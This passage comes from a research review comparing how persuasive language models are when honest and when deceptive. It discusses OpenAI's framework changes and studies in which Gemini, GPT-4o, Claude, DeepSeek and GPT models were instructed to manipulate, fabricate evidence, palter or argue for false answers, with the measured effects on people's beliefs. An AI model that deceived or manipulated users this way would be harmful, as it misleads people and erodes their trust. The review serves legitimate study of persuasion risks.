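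Several critics objected in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, said, "Downgrading deception strikes me as a mistake". He pointed to language models' growing persuasive power and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. But the old rating didn't measure deception, so keeping it would have met only part of his concern.

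The new framework still mentions deception, but only as a means to other harms. OpenAI lists it among the ways a model might undermine the safeguards on it. The company also includes "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information) in a category about models that act for long periods without human direction. Both risks are in a second tier, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track.

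Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. OpenAI's published tests hadn't covered these cases either. Their participants were American voters, people grading texts, and other models.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. OpenAI's ratings partly support her concern, since its rating for persuasion risk had recently risen from low to medium. But the rating stayed at medium from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and no published results showed a model close to high.

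The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made the most detailed case against the change. He noted that persuasion had not even moved to the second tier. The old definition of critical risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he argued that society couldn't cope with such a model even if it had prepared. The only technical reason he could find for the exclusion was that the harm might be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He thought this reasoning was mistaken, because the model might persuade people not to try to undo the harm.

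This disagreement is mainly about future models. In the voice study, most of the effect disappeared within a week, which suggests that the influence of one conversation with a 2024 model was largely reversible. The study can't show what would happen with a far more persuasive model, or with one that talks to the same person every day. Mowshowitz replies that a preparedness policy should track dangers before they arrive.

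Goldman and Kahn cited an unnamed AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who defended the decision. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with it.

The researcher's point is convincing for long campaigns, which depend on how people use a model once it is public. But a lab can test before release whether a model persuades better when it is free to lie. The test needs volunteers, two sets of instructions and a fact-check. OpenAI had already recruited thousands of participants for its GPT-4o studies.

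Goldman and Kahn also reported that some members of the European Parliament had similarly criticized a draft of the EU's code of practice for making tests for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

### OpenAI's system cards since April 2025

OpenAI no longer includes persuasion among its headline ratings. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for self-improvement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven safety findings that the company considers most important. They include cyberattacks, resistance to misuse, and the model's ability to evade monitoring, but not persuasion.

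The GPT-6 Astra card covers one of the factors OpenAI had linked to real influence operations, reporting that the model does better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. That test measures whether the model's replies follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, not whether they influence anyone's beliefs.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a rated category, it said that it would continue to study it, and its governance framework of May 2026 again lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess.

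## Direct comparisons of deceptive and honest persuasion, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI never compared an honest persuader with a deceptive one in its persuasion tests. Google DeepMind made a similar comparison in a study it published in March 2026, and three outside teams ran related experiments.

### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. For each topic, about a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative cues (explicit steering), about a third with Gemini 3 Pro instructed not to deceive (non-explicit steering), and the rest read information cards.

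The instructions changed what the model wrote. An AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of hard cases.

Participants' responses differed much less. For each subject, the researchers recorded two changes in belief and two actions, one of which cost money. A view counted as "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement. The table gives the share of eligible people whose beliefs changed, calculated from the published counts.

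| Change in belief | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy experiments, people discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition (40% and 39%, against 34%). Neither clearly raised donations. Explicit steering had no significant advantage on any of the four outcomes.

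In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. The model did far better than the cards. Explicit steering strengthened more people's views than non-explicit steering did, but it was not significantly better at reversing views or getting people to stake the bonus (62% against 60%).

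In health, people chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't. Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on both measures of belief, but not on either action. It did better partly because non-explicit steering worked so poorly, strengthening fewer people's views than the cards did. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated the model's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. Its knowledge rating rose to 3.3 under explicit steering, so the instruction to manipulate may also have made it better at conversation.

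Explicit steering was therefore significantly ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons, and the published counts put it at least slightly ahead in the other nine. The four outcomes in each subject come from the same people, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, but it looks more like a small advantage than none.

It is also hard to attribute that advantage to the model's manipulative cues, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, and policy was the one subject where explicit steering had no significant advantage. Nobody has published counts for finance or health.

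Some cues may have been counterproductive. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, while maligning outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more persuasion. These correlations are weak evidence about cause, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. The researchers revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

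None of this refutes Anthropic's 2024 finding that arguments were most persuasive when the model was free to invent facts, because a count of the eight cues can miss fabricated evidence. The judge would have caught some invented claims, since the cue definitions cover false promises and made-up dangers, but Akbulut and colleagues don't describe fact-checking the conversations. The two versions of the model may have offered much the same evidence in a different tone.

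The non-explicit version was also a poor stand-in for an honest persuader, because having a hidden goal was enough to produce a good deal of manipulation. In a set of simulated conversations, it used manipulative cues in 22.3% of replies, compared with 64.5% for the explicit version and 1.9% for a third version that the researchers told simply to help the person decide.

Google DeepMind uses this method to test its models for the danger described in its Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. King calls the level exploratory and says it concerns systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation. King does not rate Gemini 3 Pro in the announcement and refers readers to a separate safety report.

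The experiments alone would be a weak basis for a rating. Participants had at most a few dollars at stake. The researchers also count everyone who changed their mind, whatever the reason, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. A model could score well by arguing honestly, which was also true in the tests behind OpenAI's medium rating of GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o and conspiracy theories

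*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that are usually false, whereas Google DeepMind's participants mostly weighed options with no right answer. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued either for the theory or against it.

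In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. They also had an AI fact-checker score each factual claim from 0 to 100.

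| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Average accuracy of claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 / 91 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the standard safeguards made no clear difference. Debunking was more likely to produce large changes of mind, however. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for promoting the theory.

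The accuracy instruction left the effect of debunking almost unchanged but cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points.

The published averages imply that the other 85% raised belief by about 8 points. (Costello and colleagues call this a 67% reduction from the second experiment, but their figures fit an effect about 67% as large.) So being free to invent things added roughly 4 of the 12 points when the model kept arguing for the theory, and little or nothing when it argued against it.

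This is better evidence than Anthropic's that permission to fabricate can help a persuader, at least one defending a false claim, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison is between separate experiments, and an instruction to be accurate might make a model more cautious as well as more truthful. It is also unclear why, in the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4 points, almost exactly the overall average. Some theories may have more true facts that seem to support them.

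The remaining 8 points are still worrying because the model's claims in the third experiment were nearly all accurate, so a fact-checker examining them one at a time would find few errors. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect to "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

Participants could not rely on their impressions to detect the deception either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and trust in AI rose more among people who had just heard the conspiracy side. But when the researchers revealed the deception and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started. People misled outside a study would rarely get such an immediate, tailored correction.

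### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to quiz questions. In their main experiment, 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for each successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. They therefore varied whether the claim was true, but didn't separately vary how honest the evidence was.

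Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 88.6% of the time when it was true and 45.7% when it was false. They followed advice from paid human persuaders 85.1% of the time when it was true and 35.4% when it was false, so Claude's lead was larger for false advice.

Much of the 43-point gap between true and false advice does not reflect persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the answers right, so most would have "followed" true advice without hearing it. It is fairer to compare each group's accuracy with that of the people working alone, and by this measure arguing for the right answer had no advantage. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

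Comparing the changes in points favors deception when most people already know the answer. If 70 people in 100 know it, a persuader can correct at most 30 but can mislead 70. Claude's 12-point gain from honest persuasion is about 40% of the possible improvement, while its 15-point loss from deceptive persuasion is about 22% of the possible damage. By that measure, honest persuasion was clearly more effective. Which kind of persuasion the experiment favors therefore depends on which scale is used.

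In a follow-up, the team tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model. On the kinds of question used in both studies, people followed its advice 91.9% of the time when it was true and 34.7% when it was false. The rates for human persuaders in the first study were 89.8% and 28.2%, and DeepSeek's lead was significant only for false advice. Across all the follow-up's questions, DeepSeek's true advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and its false advice lowered it by 17.5. People answering these questions alone were already right 75% of the time, which left even less room for improvement.

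Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, mostly because people became less willing to accept Claude's false advice. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less often (60.5% against 72.6%). They showed no such change towards human persuaders.

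### When truth has an advantage

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at confidence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They gave people up to 30 tricky questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and recorded how sure each person was of each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The instructions allowed the models to say false things.

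The first two experiments each ended with a question the participant was especially unsure about. On that question, whether the model was right made no detectable difference to how often it persuaded people. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right.

The researchers found a different pattern when they combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's track record couldn't distort the comparison. Among people who began 50% confident in their answer, the model's success rate was only about 1 percentage point higher when it argued for the truth. Among people who began 90% confident, it was about 17 points higher. Almost all of the increase came from people who were initially right. The model's estimated chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence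 to 60% at 90% confidence, while people who were confidently wrong remained easy to correct.

A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right tend to know something that a false argument has to contradict. But confidence was generally a poor guide to knowledge, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Confidence also seems to help only if there is an argument to examine. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a hint naming the supposedly correct answer. In the early rounds, among participants who got no feedback, conversations succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones, while hints succeeded 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones. This was an exploratory analysis, and in those rounds each adviser was either always right or always wrong. But if false answers had just looked less plausible,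 hints should also have succeeded more often for true answers.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with people. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5, but not significantly, so the data don't establish that better persuaders depend less on the truth.

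Some of the truth advantage came from the models rather than from the people they were talking to. Models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true. When Jones and colleagues removed those conversations from the combined data, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became stronger. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. If newer models are better at keeping to an assigned position, the accidental safeguard of models abandoning false ones may disappear.

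The same experiments are relevant to Stafford's hope that people will stop trusting models that keep getting facts wrong. In the final conversation of the third experiment, an adviser tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were confident about. When participants had learned the right answer after each earlier round, an adviser that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. People sometimes rejected a false argument and then trusted the same adviser on the next question.

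### How the designs could produce different answers

Participants' initial confidence matters a great deal. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure and found almost no truth advantage. Jones and colleagues reported a truth advantage overall but almost none among unsure people, so the two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues didn't select people by confidence, and many of their quiz takers probably knew the answer already, which would have helped them resist false advice.

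Topics also differ in how much real evidence each side can use. Someone arguing for or against facial recognition has plenty, so permission to manipulate or invent may add little. That would fit both Google DeepMind's policy result and the *Science* study, where an instruction to fabricate didn't help. A conspiracy theory has less real evidence behind it, so someone arguing for it loses more by having to be accurate. Anthropic's topics were closer to policy questions, so invention may have added little there too.

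Finally, the experiments varied different things. In the work by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a false answer and in 7% when defending a true one. Because false answers and false evidence almost always occurred together, the truth advantage could come from the answer being true or from the evidence being accurate. Google DeepMind varied the tactics and did not measure the accuracy of the evidence.

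To separate these effects, a study would have to randomly assign people to four groups, so that true and false claims were each argued with real evidence in one group and invented evidence in another. The arguments in every group would also need to contain the same number of factual statements. Costello and colleagues came closest, but they tested the accuracy instruction in a separate experiment, and their other instructions allowed invented evidence without requiring it.
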